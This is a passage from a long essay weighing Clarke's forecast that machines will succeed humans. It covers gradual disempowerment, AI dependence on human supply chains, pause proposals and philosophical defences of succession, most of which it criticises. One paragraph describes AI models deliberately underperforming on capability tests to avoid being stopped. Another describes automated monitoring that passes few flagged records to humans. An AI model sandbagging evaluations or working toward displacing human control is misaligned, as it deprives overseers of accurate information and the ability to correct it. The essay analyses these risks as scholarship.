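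According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the mix of AI types would not change immediately after human control ended. AI systems might therefore behave well at first and much worse after many generations, so their early behavior could be misleading.

### Humans and machines as a single individual

Humans and machines could also merge rather than remain separate populations. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently, but they can now reproduce only as part of the cell. Biologists call such a change a major evolutionary transition in individuality.

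*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) suggests how humans and AI might go through a transition in individuality. In an example from *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), every child receives an AI system derived from those their parents used. Families would then pass on combinations of human and machine, and natural selection could favour some over others. Rainey warns that the humans might end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. In that case, machines would have taken the leading position without replacing humans.

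The combination of people and AI currently lacks heredity. Parents may hand down a phone, but their children mostly use the same few AI models as everyone else, so differences between families don't persist. Rainey himself describes current AI as having "persistence without descent", because companies keep updating it but it doesn't reproduce. Using AI every day is not enough for a transition either. Mills and colleagues report that critics objected to including human language in the original list of major transitions because it didn't turn independent individuals into parts of a larger one.

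Companies might evolve this way sooner than families. Rainey points out that if a firm stored its routines and knowledge in an AI system, someone could copy the system, recruit new staff and start a firm much like the original. Firms would then have the heredity they now mostly lack, and competition might favour those whose staff followed the system's instructions.

### What "intermediate stage" can mean

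Clarke's remark that organic beings are an "intermediate stage" suggests a ladder, with apes below humans and machines above. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* summarizes Ray Kurzweil's six epochs, which run from physics and chemistry to the conquest of the universe. Boudry and Friederich trace many early predictions about machines to the outdated belief that natural selection drives life towards perfection.

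The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked this picture of evolution as a ladder for much of his career. His 1987 essay "Life's Little Joke" uses the example of horses. Textbooks and museums had long shown a line running from a small animal with several toes to the large modern horse with one, but the fossils form a bush of many species, most of which left no living descendants. The history looks like a ladder only because a single twig survives, so people can trace one line back from it. Nobody draws such a ladder for antelopes, because there are too many living species to put at the top.

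Humans are also the only surviving species of a lineage that branched many times. As recently as 70,000 years ago, they probably shared the planet with Neanderthals, Denisovans and at least two small-bodied species on islands in Southeast Asia. If several of these had survived, people would be much less tempted to see *Homo sapiens* as the end point of evolutionary progress.

A species therefore counts as intermediate only in hindsight. About 375 million years ago, several kinds of fish with sturdy fins lived in shallow water, and land vertebrates descend from one such lineage. A biologist alive at the time could not have identified that lineage, because its fins had evolved for life as a fish, not in preparation for life on land. When Clarke called humans intermediate in 1968, he was making a forecast that will be true only if the later stage arrives.

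Clarke's best defense is that a sequence can have stages without having a goal. Stars like the Sun burn hydrogen for billions of years and then swell into red giants, though this change has no goal. Clarke's 2003 claim that living things had to come before intelligent machines is also about causes, so Gould's criticism does not refute it.

But astronomers can call the Sun's present state a stage because they have seen many other stars at later stages. Nobody has watched other planets go from animals to machines, so we have no known pattern for predicting what comes after humans. Clarke's causal claim implies that living things must come before intelligent machines, but not that they then disappear. Bacteria were a necessary stage on the way to animals because they filled the air with the oxygen animals needed, and they are still everywhere more than two billion years later.

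## Whether greater intelligence would let machines outlast humans

Clarke doubted that intelligence helps a species survive, but he expected machines to succeed humans largely because they would be more intelligent. If his doubt is justified, their greater intelligence is little reason to expect machines to outlast humans.

The two claims are compatible. Clarke said only that nobody had proved that intelligence has survival value, and an unproved claim can still be true. He also predicted that machines would take over, but they could do so and then break down within a century. The claims conflict only for someone who thinks machines will outlast people *because* they are cleverer. That person would have to assume that intelligence helps machines survive more reliably than it helps animals.

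### Clarke's whales

Clarke came close to this problem in "The Obsolescence of Man". In the text that Arsov transcribes, he wrote that the most intelligent mammals went back to the sea some millions of years ago. He thought life there changes so little that whales and porpoises hardly use their large brains. They now swim beside nuclear-missile submarines. "Perhaps they, not we, made the right choice," he wrote, though he thought it was too late for people to join them. The chapter predicts victory for intelligent machines, but it also suggests that some animals did better by no longer competing on intelligence.

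Clarke had the history of whales backwards. Their ancestors entered the water about 50 million years ago with fairly small brains. The brains of toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins, became much larger relative to their bodies roughly 15 million years later. Selection would also tend to shrink a large brain that an animal didn't use, because brains need so much energy. Living in the sea probably requires more intelligence than Clarke supposed.

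Intelligence did not keep whales safe. Although whales never built weapons themselves, humans used weapons to kill nearly 3 million of them in the twentieth century.

### Speed, durability and copying

Bacteria have lasted for billions of years because they multiply quickly and can live almost anywhere. Machines might likewise outlast people for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

Speed could help machines win a contest with people, as Wiener's warning implies, but it can also make a mistake fatal sooner. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The firm needed a rescue within days and soon lost its independence.

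Some machines are very durable. The space probe Voyager 1, launched in 1977, was still sending back data 46 years later. Then a memory chip failed, and the probe sent nothing readable for five months, until engineers on Earth rearranged its software to avoid the damage.

The chips that run AI wear out much sooner than people do. Meta reported in 2024 that during 54 days of training a language model on 16,384 processors, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. If every fault had been permanent and nobody had replaced anything, half the processors would have failed in under eight years, about a tenth of a human life expectancy.

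A program can outlive the chip it runs on if it is copied to other machines. If each of ten copies has an independent 10% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. But identical copies share flaws. If there is also a 1% chance that some flaw will disable every copy at once, extra copies cannot bring the risk below 1%. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

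Machines could therefore defeat people through speed and copying without being more intelligent than them, which would resolve the conflict between Clarke's claims. But so far, when machines have failed in these ways, they have needed people to fix them.

### Whether intelligence pays in space

Clarke's answer was that intelligence is useful in some places and not in others. He thought it developed through struggle, and he expected "the dullards" to stay on a placid Earth while genius flourished in space. The general idea fits the evidence from animals, since a good memory helps chickadees in harsh winters, but a flexible mind did not help pheasants whose feeders were full.

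Space is a less convincing example. A machine on Mars needs to make some decisions alone, because a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach it. But most of space is far less eventful than the sea, which Clarke considered too static to need intelligence. Voyager 1 has much less memory than a cheap phone, and a cleverer probe would not obviously have lasted longer.

Intelligence would matter more to a machine that had to find ore, make its own spare parts and build other machines. Such a machine would need to be good at both thinking and making things, and AI has advanced much further at thinking.

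### What AI could do by the end of 2026

Clarke predicted in 1964 that computers would eventually "completely outthink their makers". They are well on the way in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points.

AI also does a growing share of the work of building better AI. Anthropic said its AI model, Claude, wrote 80% of the company's code in June 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*), and its October securities filing put the share at over 90% for September. In one experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

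The tasks AI can complete alone have also become much longer. In March 2024, a version of Claude could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, roughly 240 times as long.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

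If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up some of the other work, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Clarke was right about the direction, although "completely" still goes too far. His forecast about jobs has also held up well. In his 1968 Playboy article, he expected handymen, gardeners, construction workers and fishermen to keep their jobs longest, because their work requires dexterity and adaptability more than great intelligence. AI can now prove theorems, but electricians and builders still construct the data centres where it runs.

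### Machines that build machines

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. His design has a builder that can make any machine from written instructions, a copier that duplicates instructions, and a controller. The controller first has the builder make a new machine from the instructions for the whole machine. It then has the copier duplicate those instructions and puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then reproduce in the same way.

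A self-copying machine might seem to need instructions that contain a complete description of themselves, which would have to contain another description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's machine avoids this problem because its copier duplicates the instructions without following them. Living cells also use DNA in both ways, as instructions for making proteins and as something to copy. Von Neumann described the principle several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He also saw that a copying error could pass to later generations, so such machines could meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution.

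But von Neumann assumed that his machine would have a plentiful supply of ready-made parts, which a real one would have to make. In 1980 a NASA study group designed a 100-ton factory for the Moon that would build a copy of itself in a year, and thought it might make 90 to 96% of what it needed from lunar materials. Even at 96%, each copy would need 4 tons of supplies from Earth. If the number of factories doubled every year, ten years of growth would produce 1,023 new ones and use over 4,000 tons of supplies, and the growth would stop if people stopped sending them.

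Computer chips would be among the hardest parts to make. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. The chips then need electricity, cooling and repair. Most of the money for all this comes from investors and customers, who are people or organizations that people run.

Robots do some of this work. About 4.7 million industrial robots were working in factories at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since 2001, and parts of its factory can run for weeks without supervision. But people design the robots, supply many of the parts and fix the production line. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, writes that AI would stop depending on people once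 AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. Neither existed when the paper appeared in November 2026.

If people had disappeared at the end of 2026, machines would not have outlasted them for long. Power stations would have shut down, in many cases within days, and nobody would have replaced failed chips. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason to keep people alive, at least until robots could do the maintenance.

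### Handing over control without a contest

Machines could gain control without being better than people at surviving, if people gave it to them a little at a time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improved slowly and never tried to seize power.

They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, wages and other pay for work make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70%. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers to persist, which limits how many of their deaths it can cause.

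AI could remove this protection through a series of decisions that each seem sensible. A company replaces some staff with AI because it is cheaper, and its rivals must do the same or lose business. As wages fall, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Once the government relies on taxes from AI companies, it may pay less attention to its citizens, as governments that depend on oil revenue often do.

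The obvious remedies can replace one problem with another. If the government supports people who have lost their jobs, they will depend on it at a time when it no longer needs them. Companies made rich by AI can also spend money on lobbying and advertising against new rules.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the more severe one, AI outbids people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

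Before people compete with independent machines, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that teams of humans and AI could outperform people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

Supervision is already moving from people to machines. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Each week, a monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work for further automated review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. This may be a good use of people's time, but they depend on software to choose the right records for them to review.

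Gradual disempowerment reconciles Clarke's two claims better than speed, copying or space does. Employers would adopt intelligent machines because their intelligence is useful, whether or not it helps the machines survive. This explains how machines could gain control, but not how they could outlast people. If machines still needed people to repair them, they would soon break down in an economy that let people starve.

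### Whether people would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, people would by default still own the companies and the computers. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. The critique therefore considers extreme inequality much more likely than the disempowerment of all humans.

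This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it gives little reassurance to people who own nothing. Ownership also protects people only as long as governments enforce it, and it need not bring control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend it. However, people with power usually notice when they are losing it. British kings lost theirs partly through force, not just through a series of small, sensible decisions. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, and its supporters executed him in 1649.

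According to the critique, a gradual problem also leaves time to respond. The leaders of a few governments and companies could ask honest AI advisers where events were heading and agree to change course. But this requires honest advisers and leaders who want the truth, and the critique also describes a possible future in which people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues portray people as too passive. Their account includes many processes that worsen the problem and few that counteract it. People have often organized to resist new machines. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win limits on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different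 speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their laws and institutions differ.

These examples show that people resist, though not that they usually succeed. The screenwriters won some protection, but the textile machines spread anyway. Differences between countries may not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries limit AI and others don't, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where people have the least control.

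### Why dependence may matter more than intelligence

Mohseni's paper uses a mathematical model to work out when people would benefit from living with AI. In a simplified version of the model, people bargain over a fixed stock of resources with an AI that cares nothing about them. Suppose people need 10% of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI could produce only 80% as much without their help, it could give them up to 20% of the resources without losing out, so a deal could benefit both.

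If the AI could produce 95% as much without people, it would give up at most 5% to reach a deal with them. People could then get their 10% only if, without a deal, they could also do enough damage to cost the AI more than another 5% of its output.

Whether the first kind of deal is possible depends on what share of the AI's output requires people, not on how capable the AI is. A more capable AI gains more from people's help, but it can also produce more without them, and the two effects cancel out. Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, which is plausible but isn't a result of the model. An AI that could prove any theorem would still need people if it couldn't replace a chip.

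Something similar has happened in biology. Nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done.

Losing their usefulness would not necessarily harm people. An AI that wanted nothing people had could leave them alone or, as Clarke mentioned, depart for the stars. But if more resources would always help it achieve its goals, it would gain by taking even a small share from people. Mohseni concludes that once people have lost their bargaining power, their welfare depends on whether the AI cares about them.

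Bargaining power also belongs to the particular people who supply what the AI needs. If many companies could supply the same essential part, the AI could make them compete and pay very little. A sole supplier such as ASML could demand much more, but the rest of humanity would benefit only if the supplier chose to share.

### Proposals to slow down

People still had a lot of bargaining power in 2026, and some AI company leaders wanted to use it to gain time. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow down work on the most advanced AI, or stop it for a while, so that society and safety research could keep up. The company wanted any pause to be verifiable. Without verification, each company would have a reason to continue in secret while its rivals stopped.

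In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes how others responded. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace development safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said companies should rely on independent evaluators. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

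Ghaffary also reports that Anthropic planned to let independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with much the same access to its systems and data as its own employees. Such evaluators could help verify a pause, but only if rival companies let them in too. A company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind.

Regulators would also have to decide when to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how companies divide their computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work.

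Mohseni warns against basing the decision on tests of ability alone, because a capable AI that expected to be stopped would have a reason to do badly on them. Researchers have already got language models to underperform deliberately on such tests. Mohseni wants people to track how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still comes from humans, because it is harder for a country to hide a chip factory that runs without workers than for an AI to hide what it knows.

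A five-year delay in AI development would affect whether machines succeed humans only if people used the time to make AI safer or to agree on which decisions and supplies to keep under human control. Such an agreement would be easier to reach while only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and machines still can't build their own.

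## Whether being succeeded by machines would be good

Slowing AI down to keep control of it makes sense only if losing control would be bad, and Clarke didn't think it would be. He knew this opinion was separate from his forecast. In the 1999 foreword that Arsov transcribes, Clarke stressed that *Profiles of the Future* was about the possible, not the probable, and "still less the desirable". A forecast can be right about a terrible event, so anyone who welcomes succession needs reasons beyond the evidence that it will happen.

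### Clarke's reasons for having no regrets

Clarke's first reason, given in 1962, was that no individual exists for ever, so people should not expect their species to be immortal. He borrowed Friedrich Nietzsche's image of man as a rope stretched between the animal and the superhuman, and thought that serving as this rope would be a noble purpose. In the previous chapter he had argued that death is essential for progress, because a world of immortals would soon stagnate.

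But a man murdered at thirty has lost something, even though he would have died eventually. Humans will probably die out one day too, and it still matters when and how. The point about stagnation doesn't apply to species. A society of immortals might stagnate because the same people would run everything forever, but even a very old species keeps producing new individuals.

Clarke's second reason was that modern humans had replaced earlier ones. In the 1964 broadcast that O'Toole transcribes, he added that "we presume we're an improvement", but that is the judgment of the species that replaced the others. In 1962 he had joked that the Neanderthals perhaps made "plaintive noises" when *Homo sapiens* turned up with his ugly forehead and ridiculous chin. Neanderthals seem to have looked after one another, since a man whose skeleton lay in Shanidar Cave in Iraq had lived for years with a withered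 arm and probably one blind eye. If newcomers took the hunting grounds that such a group depended on, its members had good reason to object, and the later achievements of *Homo sapiens* did nothing for them. Neanderthals who had children with the newcomers had less reason to object. Clarke's comparison leaves out how the replacement happened, which mattered greatly to the Neanderthals.

People can also be glad to exist without approving of the events that led to it. For example, many people were born only because a war brought their grandparents together, but that doesn't justify starting another war.

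Clarke's third reason was that leading to something higher is a privilege. Elon Musk posted a similar thought in October 2026, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that the scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The post doesn't quite say that, because people could send superintelligence to the stars and remain on Earth.

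Whether it is a privilege to lead to something "higher" depends on what that something is. Clarke mainly meant something more intelligent, and he relied on his doubtful rule that intelligence brings cooperation. Pride in admirable machines might be a good reason to create them, but it wouldn't be a reason for people to disappear afterwards. A teacher can be proud of a pupil who surpasses her without having to die to make room for him.

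### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children. At first he was mostly interested in who would settle space. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he expected truly smart machines by about 2010 and thought that people might be able to keep up with them in space, "but only by profoundly changing ourselves". Ten years later, in his book *Mind Children*, he welcomed a future that belonged to "the children of our minds" (quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*). He later explained that he was less alarmed than many because he considered the machines "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Jan Kulveit's critical 2025 post, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*).

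Comparing machines to children might explain why someone would feel tenderly towards a machine, but humanity already has children, and Kulveit points out that most people want those children to inherit the future. Nobody would call a man a good father if he left the family home to a robot he had built and made his daughters homeless. Most people wouldn't be the machines' parents anyway, because a few companies would have built the machines.

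Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025, has defended succession for at least a decade. Lovely's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes a 2015 talk in which Sutton imagined that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, and asked whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In July 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that, in a panel discussion that year, Sutton argued that giving advanced AI autonomy might one day be desirable, and even necessary.

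In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about succession, and Sutton gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organization has a dominant view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. The first step of his argument supports this less than he thinks, because countries can restrict a technology without agreeing on how to run the world. For example, they phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer under a treaty signed in 1987, although these were much easier to replace than AI would be. The fourth step is also doubtful, because the most intelligent people seldom run governments, and an AI that needs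 people to make its chips would have to bargain with them.

None of the four steps shows that succession would be good, and Sutton said that it could turn out well or badly. He felt positive about it for other reasons. He said that understanding intelligence would be a great achievement, and that he was open to change because the present state of the world is "pretty bad". He also thought that people could choose whether to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

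Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He added that a Russian in the 1900s could have thought the tsar was ruling badly and still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was coming. These are good replies, and calling the machines offspring wouldn't change what they did.

Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary. This seems to conflict with his claim that succession is inevitable, because it isn't inevitable if people are free to refuse it. The philosopher John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and who stays willingly although he couldn't leave. Inevitable succession could be voluntary in that sense for people who like the idea, but not for people who want to refuse it.

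### What evolution produces is not thereby good

Sutton asked Patel to step back from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". From there, Sutton saw four great stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing things it designs. Sutton writes in *The future of AI*, the summary of another talk, that if AI is the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", people should embrace it with courage and pride.

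Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly made a similar claim, calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. He describes the movement as a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

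Showing that something is natural doesn't show that it is desirable, as the biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most combative defender, argued in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He said people confused the "fittest" with the best. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He added that the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist. Evolution might explain why people have both good and bad impulses, but that doesn't show which ones they should act on. A year later he compared civilization to a garden, which lasts only as long as the gardener works against the natural process that would fill it with weeds.

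Huxley's objection is an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. Defenders of succession can answer it by adding a premise about value, for example that happier lives are better. But then they have to defend that premise, and they can't do so by citing the history of the universe.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), does rely on a premise about value. He argues that once people can design artificial creatures with much better lives than humans have, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race". The argument has five main premises:

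1. People will be able to make artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and unfulfillable desires.
3. The land, energy and materials that now support humans could support artificial creatures with better lives, and do so more efficiently.
4. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who those generations are.
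5. Humans could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people involved.

Shiller suggests that each generation could be much smaller than the one before, without anyone using force or committing suicide. The last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says that doing this would be "the good and decent thing", but he doesn't say that people have a duty to do it.

Suppose the same resources could support either 10 humans, each with a well-being of 6, or 20 artificial creatures, each with a well-being of 9. The artificial population would be better in both total well-being (180 instead of 60) and average well-being (9 instead of 6), so Shiller doesn't need to choose between the two measures.

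He defends the fourth premise by comparing it with most people's belief that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. A policy on coal affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who is born. Someone born into a hotter world can't say they would have been better off under another policy, because they would never have existed under it. If ruining the climate is still wrong, Shiller argues, it must be because choosing a worse-off future population over a better-off one is wrong. Choosing unhappy humans over happy machines would then be wrong for the same reason.

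Suppose the people of one country are happier than their neighbours, for reasons nobody can change, and need less land. The premise seems to imply that the neighbours should have fewer and fewer children until the happier people can move in. Almost everyone would reject this, even if no one used force. Shiller could reply that the neighbours would lose too much by dying out, so the cost is not comparatively low. But humans could say the same about their own extinction, and then his fifth premise would be false.

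The same argument would apply to Shiller's artificial creatures as soon as somebody designed better ones. Shiller himself extends the argument in a footnote, where he says it is about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures.

Shiller considers the objection that struggling against our limitations makes life worthwhile. He replies that designers could give their creations whatever limitations were best for them, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. Another objection is that people could improve themselves instead. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and he adds that improved humans would still need a lot of farmland.

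The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than people, and that a few small communities of humans could remain anyway. A commenter on *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, who defends a milder kind of succession, also values variety. The commenter imagines a forest better than any on Earth and would be happy for it to replace some poorer forests, but not all of them.

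Shiller concedes a lot by allowing small communities of humans, because the argument then no longer requires extinction and is only about how many humans there should be. That number could be large if machines can live in space. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines could leave the whole planet to humans and still have almost all of that light.

Shiller's claim that dying out would do comparatively little harm is also doubtful. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has suggested that much of what people do would seem pointless if they knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths. Someone searching for a cure for cancer, for instance, might see no reason to continue. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, thinks that artificial offspring could make human lives more meaningful by outlasting them. If he is right, the last humans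 might not despair. But this is a reason to create artificial offspring, which people could do without letting humanity die out.

### Whether anyone would be there

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to create what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he discusses the idea with AI researchers, including Sutton. Vox describes a symposium on the subject that he organized in New York in September 2025, with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience. Faggella told them they could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" (humans have 23 pairs) or ask "the cosmic questions". He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and said humanity might not be the best carrier. Shapiro (2026) explains in *AI is not your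 tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella believes people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once believed something similar but has changed his mind.

Faggella's comparison supports spreading consciousness more than replacing humans, because one torch can light another without going out. It also requires machines to have experiences, which they might not. If they don't, consciousness would end when the last human died. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a world of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them would be like a Disneyland without children.

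A researcher from a major AI company told a Vox reporter that he could accept human extinction because the human spirit would live on in AI, which had learned from human writing. But libraries also preserve human writing, and a world containing only libraries would not be good for anybody.

Shiller assumes that machines can be conscious and briefly argues for this in a footnote. If engineers can copy what neurons do, they should be able to build a machine that acts as people do. People already infer that other animals have experiences when similar brain processes make those animals behave like humans, and the same inference should apply to machines.

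This argument is reasonable for a machine that closely copies the brain, but much weaker for today's language models, which learned from text full of descriptions of feelings and so could talk about feelings without having any. Their statements about whether they are conscious are weak evidence. Kulveit notes that companies often instruct their AI systems to deny being conscious, while some AI characters gain followers online by claiming to be conscious.

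When people are this unsure, they have a strong reason to wait, because they can't undo their own extinction. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the machines would be conscious, in which case their future would last a million years and be worth ten times as much as humanity's. If they weren't conscious, their future would be worth nothing. Replacing humans immediately would carry a 10% chance of losing the human future for nothing, an expected loss of 0.1 human futures. If people waited a thousand years and settled the question, they would give up a thousandth of the machines' future, an expected loss of 0.009 human futures. The expected loss from immediate replacement is about eleven times as large, even though the machines would probably be conscious.

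### Consent

Shiller and Sutton both want succession to be voluntary. Kulveit doubts that it could be, and expects that it would take force or trickery.

The gradual extinction Shiller describes would need almost everyone to agree. Suppose 99% of the world's 8 billion people chose to have no children, and the remaining 80 million had enough for their population to grow by 1% a year. The population would be back to 8 billion in about 460 years. As long as people kept the right to have children, which Shiller doesn't want to take away, some humans would probably survive.

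People are more likely to lose control of their future without anyone asking them. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a big company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he thought that nobody could stop superintelligence and saw no other option. Being resigned to this future isn't the same as agreeing to it, and most people have had less influence over it than he has. Torres quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him.

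Requiring everybody's consent before any great change would be too strict. Societies adopted electricity, for example, without a worldwide vote. But people who disliked electricity could live without it, and later generations could change the laws about it. A permanent transfer of power to machines would allow neither, so it needs far more agreement than an ordinary technology does.

### Loyalty to humanity

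In 2015, Page accused Musk of being "speciesist" for wanting to stop digital minds from taking over. According to Lovely, Page has reportedly called such worries "sentimental nonsense". Shiller makes the same charge, comparing people's attachment to their species with biases in favour of their own race or sex.

The philosopher Bernard Williams answered this kind of charge in *The Human Prejudice*, a 2006 essay. Williams agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but only because nothing does. He argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which to rank humans, so people can only judge what matters from a human one. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the world would be better without humans. Williams thought the right question to ask a human who agreed with the aliens was which side that person was on.

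Williams also thought that favouring humans was different from racism. Racists usually feel the need to back up their prejudice with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "she's a human being" can be a reason for helping someone without any such claim. This isn't a complete answer, because a racist could drop the false claims and appeal to loyalty alone.

The better reply is that loyalty is acceptable within limits, and racism typically goes well beyond them. A mother may feed her own child first without believing that the child is worth more than others, but she may not steal another child's dinner. Similarly, people could refuse to give up their future for machines that don't exist yet without harming anyone, but they would not be entitled to mistreat conscious machines that did exist.

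Williams's question about which side to take is easy to answer when aliens land, but much harder when humans change gradually and each generation differs only a little from its parents. Torres, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the popular name "AI successionism" for views like Faggella's because it hides a larger group who also want posthumans to take over, but who want to become those posthumans themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his 2026 encyclical that people have a duty "to remain profoundly human". Vox's reporter finds this insufficient because humans have never stayed the same, and farming even changed the shape of their jaws.

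### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks that approval of succession spreads largely because it relieves a tension. Many people who build AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, yet they want to see themselves as good. The thought of becoming obsolete is sad, and extinction is worse. They also don't want to end up on the wrong side of history, and they have learned to associate new technology with progress. If machines are humanity's rightful heirs, this discomfort goes away, and on this view the people building them are heroes. The ideas needed for this belief were already in circulation, including contempt for human failings, Moravec's mind children, and the belief that history has a direction.

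This may well be true of some people, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because a belief can be true even if someone holds it only because the alternative is unbearable. Kulveit thinks the view is false and dangerous, but says the post is about why it spreads, and leaves most of the counter-arguments to an appendix.

In the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, one reader pointed out that people could explain away the fear of AI just as easily as successionism. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that part of the fear's appeal is the feeling of having secret and very important knowledge. Kulveit replied that ethics and forecasting are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything, and that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism in the post. But Shiller, a philosopher, argues for something very similar, so his premises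 need an answer whatever made the conclusion attractive to him.

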